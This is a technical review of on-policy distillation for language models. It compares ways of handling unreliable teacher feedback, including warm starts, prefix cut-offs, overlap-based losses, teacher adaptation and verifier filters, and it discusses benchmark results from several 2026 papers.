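The choice of loss determines whether the student learns the correction itself or only what follows it. Reverse KL barely raises the probability of a token that the student almost never writes, so a correction mainly lets the student practise on the better text after it. The same applies to tokens the teacher inserts in mixed or speculative sampling. Xu and colleagues trained with forward KL, which does not have this limit, so their students could learn the replacements directly. Their results may therefore not carry over to reverse KL.

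### Starting with a better student

A warm start improves the student before the teacher scores anything. Cui and colleagues kept the teacher and training data the same but replaced Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had collapsed when trained with the Qwen3-4B teacher, with a version that Li and colleagues had fine-tuned on good answers. The fine-tuned student never began producing truncated, repetitive text, and after distillation it averaged 16.38% on four sets of competition problems, compared with 10.16% for the base student.

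The 6.2-point difference overstates how much the warm start helped distillation, because the fine-tuned student was already stronger. The comparison doesn't include that student's score before distillation, so the 16.38% could reflect a large gain or a small one. The absence of a collapse is better evidence that the warm start helped, but fine-tuning could have prevented a collapse in more than one way. It makes the student's text more orderly, and it may also teach the student to end its answers with the same token as the teacher, which by itself prevents much of the length inflation in this pair.

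The translation experiment by Xu and colleagues shows more directly how a warm start changes the student's text. The teacher rejected 40.9% of the Gemma student's proposed tokens before fine-tuning, 4.7% after it, and 0.1% by the end of distillation. The teacher therefore accepted nearly all of the student's tokens when distillation began, which explains why speculative sampling added so little in the right-hand half of the table.

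Fine-tuning the student before distillation does not guarantee that it will avoid degenerate text. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their students on 33,000 solutions first, and plain distillation still led to abrupt truncation and repetition. Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned their students first, but the students still learned to write degenerate strings when text was sampled without the teacher. Fine-tuning makes repetitive loops rarer at the start of distillation, but even rare loops can become more common as training continues.

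Too much fine-tuning can also do harm. Xu and colleagues started distillation from three checkpoints of the same student's fine-tuning, and the one that had overfitted its training data led to worse results than the fully trained checkpoint or a much earlier one. Overfitting is hard to avoid with only 100 examples, and in that setting fine-tuning before distillation lowered the GSM8K accuracy of speculative sampling from 18.8% to 16.7%. It still raised the accuracy of on-policy distillation from 12.1% to 16.1%, because the text of a student without fine-tuning was worse than an overfitted student's.

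Xu and colleagues also tried switching from reference answers to the student's own answers halfway through distillation. This often did worse than using one kind of text throughout. They attribute this to the abrupt change of data, though each phase also had only half the usual number of steps.

### Less practice on the student's own mistakes

Any method that makes the text more familiar to the teacher also gives the student less practice at continuing its own imperfect text. Xu and colleagues measured both sides of this tradeoff with perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. For 100 translation prompts, they scored three kinds of text with the teacher and with the student before fine-tuning.

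| Text | Perplexity under the teacher | Perplexity under the student |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own answers | 46.8 | 44.0 |
| Speculative sampling | 10.8 | 358 |
| Reference translations | 1.57 | 5,606 |

Speculative text was far more likely under the teacher than the student's own answers, but its perplexity under the student was eight times as high. The reference translations are an extreme case, partly because the teacher had trained on this dataset.

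The gap narrows as the student improves, but not always to zero. If replacements were independent, only about 6% of 50-token translations would contain no teacher tokens at a replacement rate of 5.4%. At the fine-tuned student's rate of 0.1%, about 95% would contain none. In MiniLLM, the teacher's share of the draws stays at 20% until training ends. In use, the student has to continue after the tokens that the teacher would have replaced.

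In these experiments, the scores for speculative sampling show that the better text helped the student more than the lost practice hurt it. However, the answers were short, so one mistake had little chance to lead to others. A student that reasons for 10,000 tokens has many more chances to go wrong and recover.

The value of the lost practice also depends on the teacher. If the student's text is stuck in a loop that the teacher would only continue, the student loses nothing by not training on it. If the student has just made a multiplication error and the teacher would assign a high probability to going back and checking it, dropping that text removes one of the most useful examples in the batch. A rule based on the probability the teacher assigns to each token treats both cases alike.

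## Which parts of the student's text and the teacher's signal should be left out?

Developers can also remove unreliable feedback from the loss without changing how the student samples text. They can exclude whole answers, the later part of each answer, or the teacher's probabilities for some tokens. The difficulty with every such filter is that the text the teacher judges unreliably is often the text where the student most needs correcting.

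### Dropping answers that reach the length limit

Cui and colleagues tried the coarsest filter on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the student that had learned to keep writing until it reached the length limit. They set the loss to zero for every rollout that reached 8,192 tokens and changed nothing else. At first the masked run closely followed the original, because few rollouts were long enough to be masked. As more rollouts became long and repetitive, the original run collapsed, while the masked run recovered.

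The table gives average accuracy on AMC23 and three years of AIME. The student scored 1.44% before distillation.

| Teacher | Plain distillation | Long answers masked | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.16% | 13.24% | 3.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.41% | 10.92% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.49% | 13.07% | 2.58 |

The gains are uneven across tests. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, masking raised accuracy on AMC23 from 28.31% to 32.83% but lowered it on AIME25 and AIME26. The losses were one and two answers out of 120, so they may be due to chance.

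With the Qwen3-4B teacher, only about 10% of the student's answers counted toward the loss. The student did better this way than with feedback on every answer, although it still had to generate all of them.

The recovery also suggests that penalties on the end token did not sustain this collapse alone. Masking removes only unfinished answers, which contain no end token, so it reversed the collapse while leaving every penalty on stopping in place. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment did not vary the end tokens.

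A length filter can't distinguish a loop from a sound solution that needed to be long, so it probably removes more feedback on hard problems than on easy ones. It also discards the whole rollout, even when the opening is good. If a rollout starts looping at token 1,000, the teacher's feedback on the earlier tokens may be usable, and it covers the step where the student went wrong.

### Training on the opening only

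Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, train only on the opening of the student's answer. They stop each training rollout after a fixed number of tokens and compute the loss on those tokens alone. Their main aim was to save compute. They had found that the gap between teacher and student was largest near the start of an answer, and that untrained students solved more problems when they continued from a teacher's opening.

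The teacher was Qwen3-8B, and the baseline trained on answers of up to 16,384 tokens. The table gives accuracy on AIME24 and on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects.

| Training text | 8B student, AIME24 | 8B student, MMLU-Pro | 1.7B student, AIME24 | 1.7B student, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before distillation) | 5.2 | 26.5 | 0.2 | 9.1 |
| First 256 tokens | 30.8 | 58.9 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
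| First 1,024 tokens | 36.5 | 60.5 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| First 2,048 tokens | 39.2 | 61.3 | 7.3 | 12.0 |
| Growing cut-off | 44.0 | 66.1 | 10.6 | 39.4 |
| Full answers | 44.2 | 66.5 | 10.0 | 41.3 |

Training on the first 2,048 tokens gave the larger student most of the benefit with less than a tenth of the compute. The smaller student improved at competition mathematics but became almost useless on general questions. After training on the first 1,024 tokens, it scored 1.1% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question. Guessing would give about 25%, so it presumably failed to produce readable answers. During this training, the smaller student's gap from the teacher on later tokens also widened, while the larger student's narrowed.

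The growing cut-off avoids this damage. It starts at one token and rises by 256 at every step, reaching about 15,000 tokens by the end of a 60-step run. It matched full-length training with less than half the compute. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) proposes a similar schedule, partly so that the student learns to match the teacher on early text before it trains on later text, where the teacher's feedback is less reliable.

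Zhang and colleagues also tested whether late feedback helps by itself. They trained the 8-billion-parameter student with a loss on only one 1,024-token block of each answer, and varied the block's position. After 30 steps, the student scored 34.8% on AIME24 with the opening block, between 15.8% and 22.5% with each of the next three, and 23.8% with the final block. Late feedback helped much less than early feedback, but it still raised accuracy well above the initial 5.2%.

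Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, went further and trained on only the first 100 tokens, because the teacher's accuracy falls when it has to complete student text. In most runs they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The table gives each run's best score on MATH500.

| Student and teacher | Before | Full answers | First 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
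| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B | 50.95 | 62.35 | 65.85 |
| The same pair, training every weight | 50.95 | 58.20 | 56.20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B | 69.20 | 65.85 | 69.20 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 73.80 | 5.40 | 75.15 |

In the last two rows, full-length training made both students worse, while training with the early cut-off left them about where they started. The models in the last row split text into tokens differently, so the software had to match their tokens by position in the text. Errors in that matching may have contributed to the breakdown, in which case it would be weak evidence about the teacher's judgment.

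Early cut-offs also remove most end tokens from the loss, which makes their gains hard to interpret. In the control described earlier, ignoring end tokens greatly reduced truncation when a base student learned from a post-trained teacher. Both students in the larger table are base models with a post-trained teacher, so the same effect could explain their gains, and their results don't show that the teacher's late feedback was poor.

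A fixed number of tokens also suits some answers better than others. Zu and colleagues apply the loss to the first 20% of each answer. In their tests, this worked better than applying it to the whole answer, and applying it to the final 20% worked worst. They also found that the 100-token method beat full-length training for two of three teacher-student pairs. In the third, where the student's answers averaged about 12,000 tokens, it scored slightly lower, 34.09 against 34.67.

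### Stopping where the teacher has no clear preference

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade*, choose a separate cut-off for each answer. They call the teacher's feedback locally teachable if it clearly distinguishes between the tokens the student might write next. In their main experiment, with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct teaching Qwen3-1.7B, late tokens still had an average reward of about −0.3 after ordinary distillation, but their rewards varied much less from token to than early tokens' rewards did. If every token gets the same negative reward, the student can't learn which one to prefer.

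Their rule has four steps.

1. At each position, the software takes the student's four most likely next tokens.
2. It computes the margin, which is the log of the teacher's highest probability among those four minus the log of its second highest.
3. It averages the margins within each sentence and takes the log of one plus that average.
4. It checks whether a single drop describes the resulting series better than a constant level does. If so, it removes all feedback after the drop.

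If the teacher's two highest probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, the margin is log 6, or 1.79. If they are 0.31 and 0.29, it is 0.07.

For the fourth step, Liu and colleagues use the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a description for each extra number it needs. Let $\mathrm{RSS}_0$ be the squared error around one average for all $n$ sentences, and $\mathrm{RSS}_1$ the squared error around separate averages before and after the best drop. Apart from a small constant for numerical stability, the rule accepts the drop if

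$$n \log\frac{\mathrm{RSS}_0}{\mathrm{RSS}_1} > 2\log n.$$

For a 50-sentence answer, the split must reduce the squared error by at least 14.5%. Half of the cut-offs fell within the first 13% of their answers. The software scales up the rewards before the cut-off so that each answer keeps its total weight in the loss.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Feedback used in training | Average accuracy |
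|---|---|
| None (before distillation) | 24.9% |
| Full answers | 36.8% |
| First 1,024 tokens | 38.7% |
| First 4,096 tokens | 39.4% |
| First 8,192 tokens | 38.6% |
| The rule's cut-offs, shuffled among answers | 38.0% |
| The rule's own cut-offs | 40.1% |

Every cut-off scored higher than full-length feedback. Differing end tokens probably don't explain this, because both models were post-trained Qwen3 models. The shuffled cut-offs keep the same range of positions but assign them to the wrong answers. Their lower score suggests that the margin contains information about where to stop.

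The advantage over a fixed cut-off is less certain. Liu and colleagues chose four candidate tokens because that setting gave the best average on these same benchmarks. With 2, 16 or 32 candidates, the rule scored 38.7%, 39.3% and 39.0%, all slightly below the best fixed cut-off. With larger students, though, the rule beat a fixed cut-off of 2,048 tokens, by 53.9% to 52.5% for a 4-billion-parameter student and 55.2% to 54.7% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Those students scored 51.6% and 53.1% with full-length feedback.

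The margin is also a poor detector of loops. In the earlier example, the teacher gives repeating a probability of 0.99, so the margin is at least log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, and a loop looks like the most teachable part of the answer. The rule would remove the loop only if the margin had already dropped before the loop began.

### Cutting only the wrong answers

If the final answer can be checked, training can treat correct and incorrect answers differently. Wang and colleagues do this in self-distillation, with a teacher that sees a reference solution. As the student's part of the text grew, their teacher lost accuracy only on incorrect answers. They therefore keep feedback on all of each correct answer but only on the first 100 tokens of each incorrect one, the point where the teacher's entropy curves for the two groups last cross.

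They also change the loss, using forward KL for correct answers and reverse KL for incorrect ones. Forward KL rewards tokens that the student underestimates and limits the penalty on tokens it overestimates, while reverse KL penalises overestimated tokens more heavily. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

| Student | Before | Ordinary self-distillation | First 100 tokens of every answer | Outcome-dependent method |
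|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 42.3 | 38.2 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.1 | 62.6 | 61.4 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.7 | 63.7 | 63.7 | 66.4 |

The uniform 100-token cut never beat ordinary self-distillation here, unlike in the results of Zhou and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also varied the cut within their own method, and accuracy fell both when they cut every answer and when they cut none. Later feedback therefore helped on correct answers and hurt on incorrect ones, at least for this kind of teacher.

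Keeping only the first 100 tokens of incorrect answers gives the student less correction of its mistakes. In an answer of several thousand tokens, the decisive error usually comes well after token 100, so the teacher's response to it never enters the loss. The short openings still have a large influence because the software averages the loss within each answer. A token in one of these openings counts 100 times as much as a token in a correct answer of 10,000 tokens. The student may be learning mainly how to begin solutions and how to write successful ones.

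The method also loses an advantage of distillation because it needs an answer key and complete rollouts. But it did less damage to other skills. Training on mathematics lowered the Qwen3-4B student's score on a programming benchmark from 60.3 to 49.2 with ordinary self-distillation, but only to 54.1 with the outcome-dependent method.

### Does the student still learn to finish?

A loss that leaves out the end of every answer can't teach the student when to stop. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* adds that other behaviour that usually appears late, such as self-correction, may get too little training. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* that a fixed cut-off also changes the training objective, because nothing makes up for the missing tokens.

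Even so, answer lengths in two experiments give little sign that students lost the ability to end an answer. Students that Zhou and colleagues trained on 100 tokens wrote answers with a median length of about 380 tokens, compared with 1,530 after full-length training. Zu and colleagues' 20% cut-off never includes an end token either, yet answers averaged 10,875 tokens with one teacher and 19,631 with another, compared with 12,241 and 19,129 after full-length training.

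One possible reason is that much of the student's old behaviour survived training. Zu and colleagues started with post-trained students that could already end an answer. Zhou and colleagues mostly trained a small set of added weights, on only 3,200 rollouts per run. A student that already stops reliably may keep doing so if training changes it only slightly. The small base student that failed on general questions did not already stop reliably. The growing cut-off, which eventually reaches the end of most answers, restored its scores.

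Random cut-offs offer a way to shorten rollouts without leaving the ending untaught. Zhang, Tang and colleagues draw a new stopping point for each rollout and give late tokens extra weight to make up for their rarity. With a length limit $L$ and blocks of $K$ tokens, where $K$ divides $L$, the chance that generation is allowed to reach position $t$ is

$$p_t = \frac{L - K\lfloor (t-1)/K \rfloor}{L},$$

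and the loss at that position has weight $1/p_t$. With a limit of 8,000 and blocks of 1,000, token 500 has a weight of 1, token 4,500 a weight of 2 and token 7,500 a weight of 8. On average, the gradients then add up to the same total as with complete rollouts.

This method generated 25% to 48% fewer tokens than full-length training and ran 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast, with similar accuracy. It restores the full weight of late feedback whether or not that feedback is reliable, so it is not a filter. Its accuracy doesn't show whether late feedback is useful, because full-length training includes that feedback too.

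### Comparing several candidates at each token

Filters can also work inside a single position. Sampled-token distillation uses one of the teacher's probabilities there, and Fu and colleagues replace it with a comparison over the teacher's $K$ most likely tokens. Call that list $S$. The software rescales both models' probabilities so that they sum to one on the list:

$$\hat\pi(v \mid c) = \frac{\pi(v \mid c)}{\sum_{u \in S}\pi(u \mid c)}, \qquad \hat q(v \mid c) = \frac{q(v \mid c)}{\sum_{u \in S} q(u \mid c)}.$$

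The loss at the prefix is the reverse KL between the rescaled probabilities:

$$\sum_{v \in S} \hat\pi(v \mid c)\,\log\frac{\hat\pi(v \mid c)}{\hat q(v \mid c)}.$$

The table works through a list of three tokens with made-up probabilities.

| Token | Student | Teacher | Student, rescaled | Teacher, rescaled | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.16 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.26 |
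| C | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| All others | 0.20 | 0.10 | not on the list | not on the list | 0 |

After rescaling, the probabilities and pushes match those in the earlier three-token example. A sampled-token update would raise C's logit whenever the student drew A, which is half the time. Comparing all the candidates at once removes this noise, because the pushes are the same whichever token the student wrote.

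Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. The student started at 28.2.

| Method | Average | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | 36.4 | 10.0 | 16.7 |
| Sampled token, special tokens masked | 40.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| Top-K matching | 41.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Top-K matching, special tokens masked | 41.5 | 23.3 | 23.3 |

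Masking special tokens, such as end markers that the student and teacher write differently, accounts for most of the improvement over the sampled-token baseline. Top-K matching's remaining one-point lead over the masked baseline comes entirely from AIME25, where it solved three more of the 30 problems. On the other four benchmarks, it tied or did worse. The top-K runs also used top-p sampling, unlike the sampled-token runs.

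Other results are more favourable. When training alternated between mathematics and a simulated household task, the mathematics average was 34.8 with sampled tokens, 36.6 with masking and 41.7 with top-K matching. On a simulated shopping task, top-K matching raised the success rate from 50.0% to 57.8%. Both models in the shopping experiment came from the same base model, so mismatched special tokens probably don't explain the gain.

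The choice of list can greatly affect the results. Adding the sampled token to the teacher's list raised the average to 42.9 in the mathematics-only runs, but in the alternating runs it lowered the mathematics average to 26.9, below the untrained student's 28.2. Fu and colleagues do not establish why.

None of this helps when the teacher's whole distribution is misleading. Suppose that inside a loop the teacher gives the repeating token a probability of 0.99 and gives two tokens that leave the loop 0.006 and 0.004. The student gives the same tokens 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. Top-K matching pushes the repeating token's logit up by 0.216, the same as the average push from sampled-token distillation. The student gets that push on every visit, including those where it leaves the loop. Top-K matching reduces the noise in the comparison with the teacher but doesn't remove the bias in the teacher's probabilities.

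### Using the overlap between the two models

Rescaling also hides how much probability the student puts outside the list. In the three-token example, a student with probabilities of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.05 on the list would have a loss of zero, although half of its probability lies elsewhere. Zu and colleagues found a related weakness at positions where the two models' 16 most likely tokens initially overlapped by less than 30%. Top-K training raised the average overlap there only from 26.5% to 28.2%. Reverse KL does little to raise the probability of tokens that the student rarely writes, so the teacher's preferred tokens remained unlikely.

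Their remedy adds an entry for "everything else" to the list and chooses the loss by overlap. For a token with overlap $\rho$, the software sets

$$\alpha = 1 - 2\,\frac{\rho - \rho_{\min}}{\rho_{\max} - \rho_{\min}},$$

where the minimum and maximum come from the retained tokens in the same update. At the lowest overlap, $\alpha$ is 1 and the loss is forward KL, which can raise tokens the student almost never writes. At the highest, $\alpha$ is −1 and the loss is reverse KL. Values in between blend the two. Below the median overlap, the list holds the teacher's top 16 tokens, and above it only the tokens that both models rank in their top 16.

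This overlap gate determines how to train on a token, but not where training stops, which is always after 20% of the answer. With three teacher-student pairs, the complete method improved on ordinary top-K distillation by 1.89, 4.81 and 5.29 points across seven benchmarks. Nearly half of the 4.81 points came from one benchmark, on which ordinary distillation had left the student worse than before training. Zu and colleagues tested the two parts separately on the third pair. The cut-off alone beat full-length training, the gate alone did better still, and the combination did best.

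Other methods discard feedback when overlap is low. *Prefix-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes Prune-OPD, which gives later text less weight after overlap has been low several times and then shortens future rollouts. In that paper's comparisons, Prune-OPD often sped up training the most but could lower accuracy. Low overlap may mean that the teacher's feedback is unreliable because the text is unfamiliar, but it also occurs where the student is about to make a mistake and the teacher gives a different continuation higher probability. Zu and colleagues train on such positions with a stronger loss, while Prune-OPD gradually drops the text that follows them.

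Low overlap also fails to identify loops, because the two models agree almost perfectly on them. Zhang and colleagues describe a method called KAT that does the reverse of Prune-OPD, stopping a rollout when the KL divergence stays low over several consecutive stretches. That would catch a loop, but it could also end a long, correct calculation that both models can do easily. Cutting off the easy calculation would lose little training signal, since nearly matching probabilities produce almost no update. Discarding tokens where the models disagree is riskier. In the comparison by Zu and colleagues, TIP kept only tokens where the student was uncertain, or confident and in disagreement with the teacher. It beat training on every token with all three pairs, by 0.61 to 2.78 points.

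## Can the teacher or its scores be corrected?

Developers can try to improve unreliable feedback instead of discarding it. They can retrain the teacher on student text, or compare its rewards with the result from a verifier, software that marks a final answer right or wrong.

### Training the teacher on the student's text

Zhang and colleagues developed Student-Prefix Teacher Adaptation (SPTA), which trains the teacher before distillation to continue a student's answers. Their completion test showed how much accuracy teachers lose when they do this.

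1. The untrained student writes four answers to each problem. The software keeps one at random and cuts it at a random point between 1% and 90% of its length.
2. The teacher writes eight continuations of this opening, without seeing the reference answer. The verifier gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the correct continuations more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. It updates the teacher only on tokens the teacher wrote.
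4. The developers freeze the teacher and run ordinary on-policy distillation on fresh student rollouts.

Step 3 compares the eight continuations with one another. Each one's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of the eight are correct, each correct one gets +1.29 and each incorrect one −0.77. If all eight have the same result, the group produces no update.

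Write $c$ for the problem plus the student's opening, $z$ for the continuation and $R$ for the verifier's reward. The teacher's training maximises

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(\cdot \mid c)}\left[R(c, z)\right].$$

Distillation later takes its targets from the same probabilities $q(\cdot \mid c)$, so Zhang and colleagues expect this training to improve the token rewards too.

The table gives the students' average accuracy on five sets of competition problems. The control teacher received the same amount of reinforcement learning but always started from the problem alone.

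| Teacher and student | Before | Original teacher | Teacher after ordinary reinforcement learning | Teacher trained on student openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-4B-Base | 12.49 | 31.52 | 31.97 | 35.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 1.5B model of the same family | 29.58 | 30.20 | 32.36 | 33.23 |
| JustRL-1.5B, the same 1.5B student | 29.58 | 41.97 | not tested | 42.79 |

The evidence for training on student openings is clearest in the first pair, where it added 3.3 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. In the second pair, distillation from the original teacher barely helped, but ordinary reinforcement learning accounted for most of the improvement. The third pair gained 0.8 points overall but lost 5.3 points on one of the five tests. Each result comes from a single training run, and Zhang and colleagues warn against reading much into the smaller differences.

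A change of mode may explain part of the gain in the first pair. An opening written by a base model may make Qwen3-4B answer directly instead of reasoning at length. Rewarding correct answers could restore the long reasoning, which would help the student even if the teacher became no better at recognising mistakes.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, tested the same idea with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a teacher that has no separate long-reasoning mode. The student was Qwen3-1.7B, which averaged 22.51% on eight mathematics benchmarks before training. The table compares three versions of the teacher. The second column gives each version's average accuracy after the first 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of a student's answer.

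| Teacher | Accuracy from scratch | Accuracy from student openings | Student after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.80 | 53.66 | 39.96 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 61.60 | 54.15 | 39.37 |
| Trained on student openings | 60.20 | 56.70 | 41.26 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the teacher that was best at solving problems, but its student scored lowest, 0.6 points below the original teacher's student. Training the teacher on student openings raised the student's score to 1.3 points above that of the original teacher's student. Both differences are small, and each comes from one run.

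Ma and colleagues' full method, Prep-OPD, also lets the teacher write short passages within the student's rollouts. The student scored 45.35% with the ordinary reinforcement-trained teacher and 47.65% with the prepared one, and the advantage held across all three random seeds. To separate the teacher's two roles, Ma and colleagues compared two further runs in which the prepared teacher wrote the passages and only the teacher scoring the tokens differed. The student scored 47.65% when the prepared teacher scored the tokens and 46.67% when the ordinary teacher did. That one-point difference is the most direct evidence that preparation improved the teacher's scores themselves.

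Developers with a verifier could skip the teacher and train the student directly with reinforcement learning. In these experiments, doing so raised Qwen3-1.7B to only 30.75%, well below every distilled student in the table.

### Why a closer teacher can beat a stronger one

ULab UIUC's *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved by reinforcement learning was a better teacher than an unadapted 8-billion-parameter one. The group attributes this to the smaller teacher being closer to the student, even when the two teachers are about equally accurate.

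To see why closeness could matter, suppose a student writes a correct step with probability 0.2. A teacher made from a similar model by reinforcement learning might give that step 0.6, for a reward of +1.1. A stronger teacher that would word the step differently might give the student's version only 0.02, for a reward of −2.3. Most of the stronger teacher's probability would be on a phrasing that the student almost never samples, and reverse KL barely raises the probability of such tokens. The student is therefore penalised for a correct step without effectively learning the replacement.

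ULab UIUC's comparison changes both the teacher's size and its training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of closeness. Reinforcement learning on similar problems may also have taught the smaller model something useful. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that this training is not enough on its own, because it made their larger teacher more accurate without helping the student.

However, a teacher very similar to the student can teach only what its extra training added. The earlier audit that found no newly solvable problems involved teachers of this kind.

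### Dropping answers on which teacher and verifier disagree

A verifier can also check a fixed teacher's rewards during distillation. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, average the token rewards over each answer and call the result $G$. With $R = 1$ for a correct answer and $R = 0$ for an incorrect one, their rule is

$$m = \mathbf{1}\left[(2R-1)\,G \ge 0\right].$$

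The loss includes the answer if $m$ is 1 and excludes it if $m$ is 0. The factor $2R-1$ is +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones, so the rule keeps correct answers whose average reward is positive and incorrect answers whose average reward is negative.

Suppose a student solves an equation correctly by trial and error, where the teacher would have factorised. If the average reward is −0.15, then $(2R-1)G$ is −0.15 and the rule drops the answer. Another student makes an early slip, and the rest of the solution follows predictably from it. If this wrong answer has an average reward of +0.02, the product is −0.02 and the rule drops it too. Unlike the outcome-dependent cut-offs described earlier, this rule keeps or drops whole answers.

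In all these experiments, the teachers had been through reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks or three programming benchmarks.

| Student | Subject | Before | Ordinary distillation | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 21.77 | 40.68 | 45.88 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics | 26.30 | 44.34 | 49.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Mathematics | 60.55 | 64.43 | 69.34 |
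| Qwen3-4B-Base | Programming | 15.81 | 55.04 | 58.97 |

The gains of four to five points are large for a rule that added about 2% to training time. Their cause is less clear, because $G$ was negative for 94% of answers in the Qwen3-8B-Base run. As described earlier, a negative average is common even for correct answers, so it does not by itself indicate bad feedback.

The rule dropped 48.6% of all answers in that run, and at most 5.8% of answers had a positive average. These figures imply that it discarded at least 89% of the correct answers. Gan and colleagues write that training keeps nearly all correct answers at first, which is hard to reconcile with those averages. The student seems to have trained mostly on its mistakes.

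Further tests on the same student make it doubtful that the discarded feedback was harmful. Training only on the answers that the rule would drop gave 43.41%, less than a point below ordinary distillation. Dropping only the correct answers with negative averages gave 45.31%, and dropping only the incorrect answers with positive averages gave 45.83%. Each change alone added 1.0 to 1.5 points, but both together added 5.1. Gan and colleagues read this as support for both halves of the rule, but they don't explain why the combined gain is so much larger than the sum of the separate gains. Repeated runs would show how much of that difference is due to chance.

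### Adjusting how closely to follow the teacher

Comparing answers to the same problem avoids the trouble with signs. Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, use such a comparison to decide how far training should follow the teacher on each problem. They score a whole answer by

$$D_i = \sum_t \log\frac{q(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the student from before training. For each problem, the software computes the correlation $\rho$ between these scores and the verifier's results over four answers. It then replaces the teacher's probabilities with a new target,

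$$q'(v \mid c) \propto q(v \mid c)^{1+\lambda\rho}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid c)^{-\lambda\rho}.$$

The target moves past the teacher, further from the original student, when the teacher's scores agree with the verifier, and back towards the original student when they disagree. The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 0.25, which keeps the adjustment modest. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the teacher gives the first a probability of 0.60 while the original student gives it 0.30. The target is then 0.67 under perfect agreement and 0.52 under perfect disagreement, so training moves the student well towards the teacher even when the scores and the verifier disagree.

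The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. Both students learned from the same Qwen3-4B teacher, which had been through reinforcement learning.

| Method | Qwen3-4B student | Qwen3-1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 64.71 | 50.88 |
| Distillation plus a separate verifier reward | 64.75 | 50.97 |
| Always moving past the teacher by the same amount | 65.25 | 52.34 |
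| Adjusting by agreement with the verifier | 66.38 | 53.32 |

Adding the verifier's reward to the loss did almost nothing. Using it to adjust the target helped more, but part of that gain came from the fixed adjustment, which needs no verifier. In about 65% of the groups, all four answers had the same result, so the correlation was undefined and the software used the fixed adjustment. Shi and colleagues found the correlation was positive on average but varied widely between problems. With only four answers per group, much of that variation may be noise.

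### When the verifier drowns out the teacher

Adding a verifier's reward can also destabilise training. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied a loss that weights distillation by $\alpha$ and reinforcement learning by $1-\alpha$. The experiments used self-distillation, with a frozen copy of the initial student as the teacher.

Let $g_D$ and $g_R$ be the gradients of the two losses, $\kappa$ the ratio of their sizes $\lVert g_R\rVert / \lVert g_D\rVert$, and $\varphi$ the angle between them. For a small step, the combined update makes the distillation loss worse whenever

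$$\cos\varphi < -\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,\kappa}.$$

Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average $\kappa$ ranged from about 1,400 to 12,700. With equal weights and $\kappa = 3{,}400$, the threshold is −0.0003. The average cosine in the Qwen runs was −0.009, so even nearly perpendicular gradients were enough to push the student away from its teacher. Part of the imbalance may come from the loss, which caps the divergence at each position at 0.05. Positions above the cap, where the teacher disagrees most with the student, contribute no gradient.

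The two signals also conflict at individual tokens. A verifier's reward applies equally to every token of an answer, so a correct calculation in a failed solution receives the same penalty as the mistake after it. Jiang and colleagues found that the gradients from the two signals pointed in opposing directions at about 40% of token positions.

They tested the consequences with single updates on 30 correct answers. At the conflicting positions, each signal alone raised the average log probability of the student's tokens, but the combined update lowered it. To a first approximation, a weighted average of two increases should also be an increase. The result shows an interaction, but their explanation doesn't fully account for it.

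Their remedy, M3, rescales both signals to a similar size at every token. One version, M3-Select, then removes the teacher's signal wherever the gradients conflict, while M3-Soft only reduces it. After 500 steps on grade-school arithmetic with Qwen3-1.7B, the average training reward was close to zero with the plain mixture, 0.81 with M3-Select and 0.87 with M3-Soft. Reinforcement learning without a teacher also collapsed in this setting, though later than the mixture, so conflict between the signals cannot be the only cause of the collapse.

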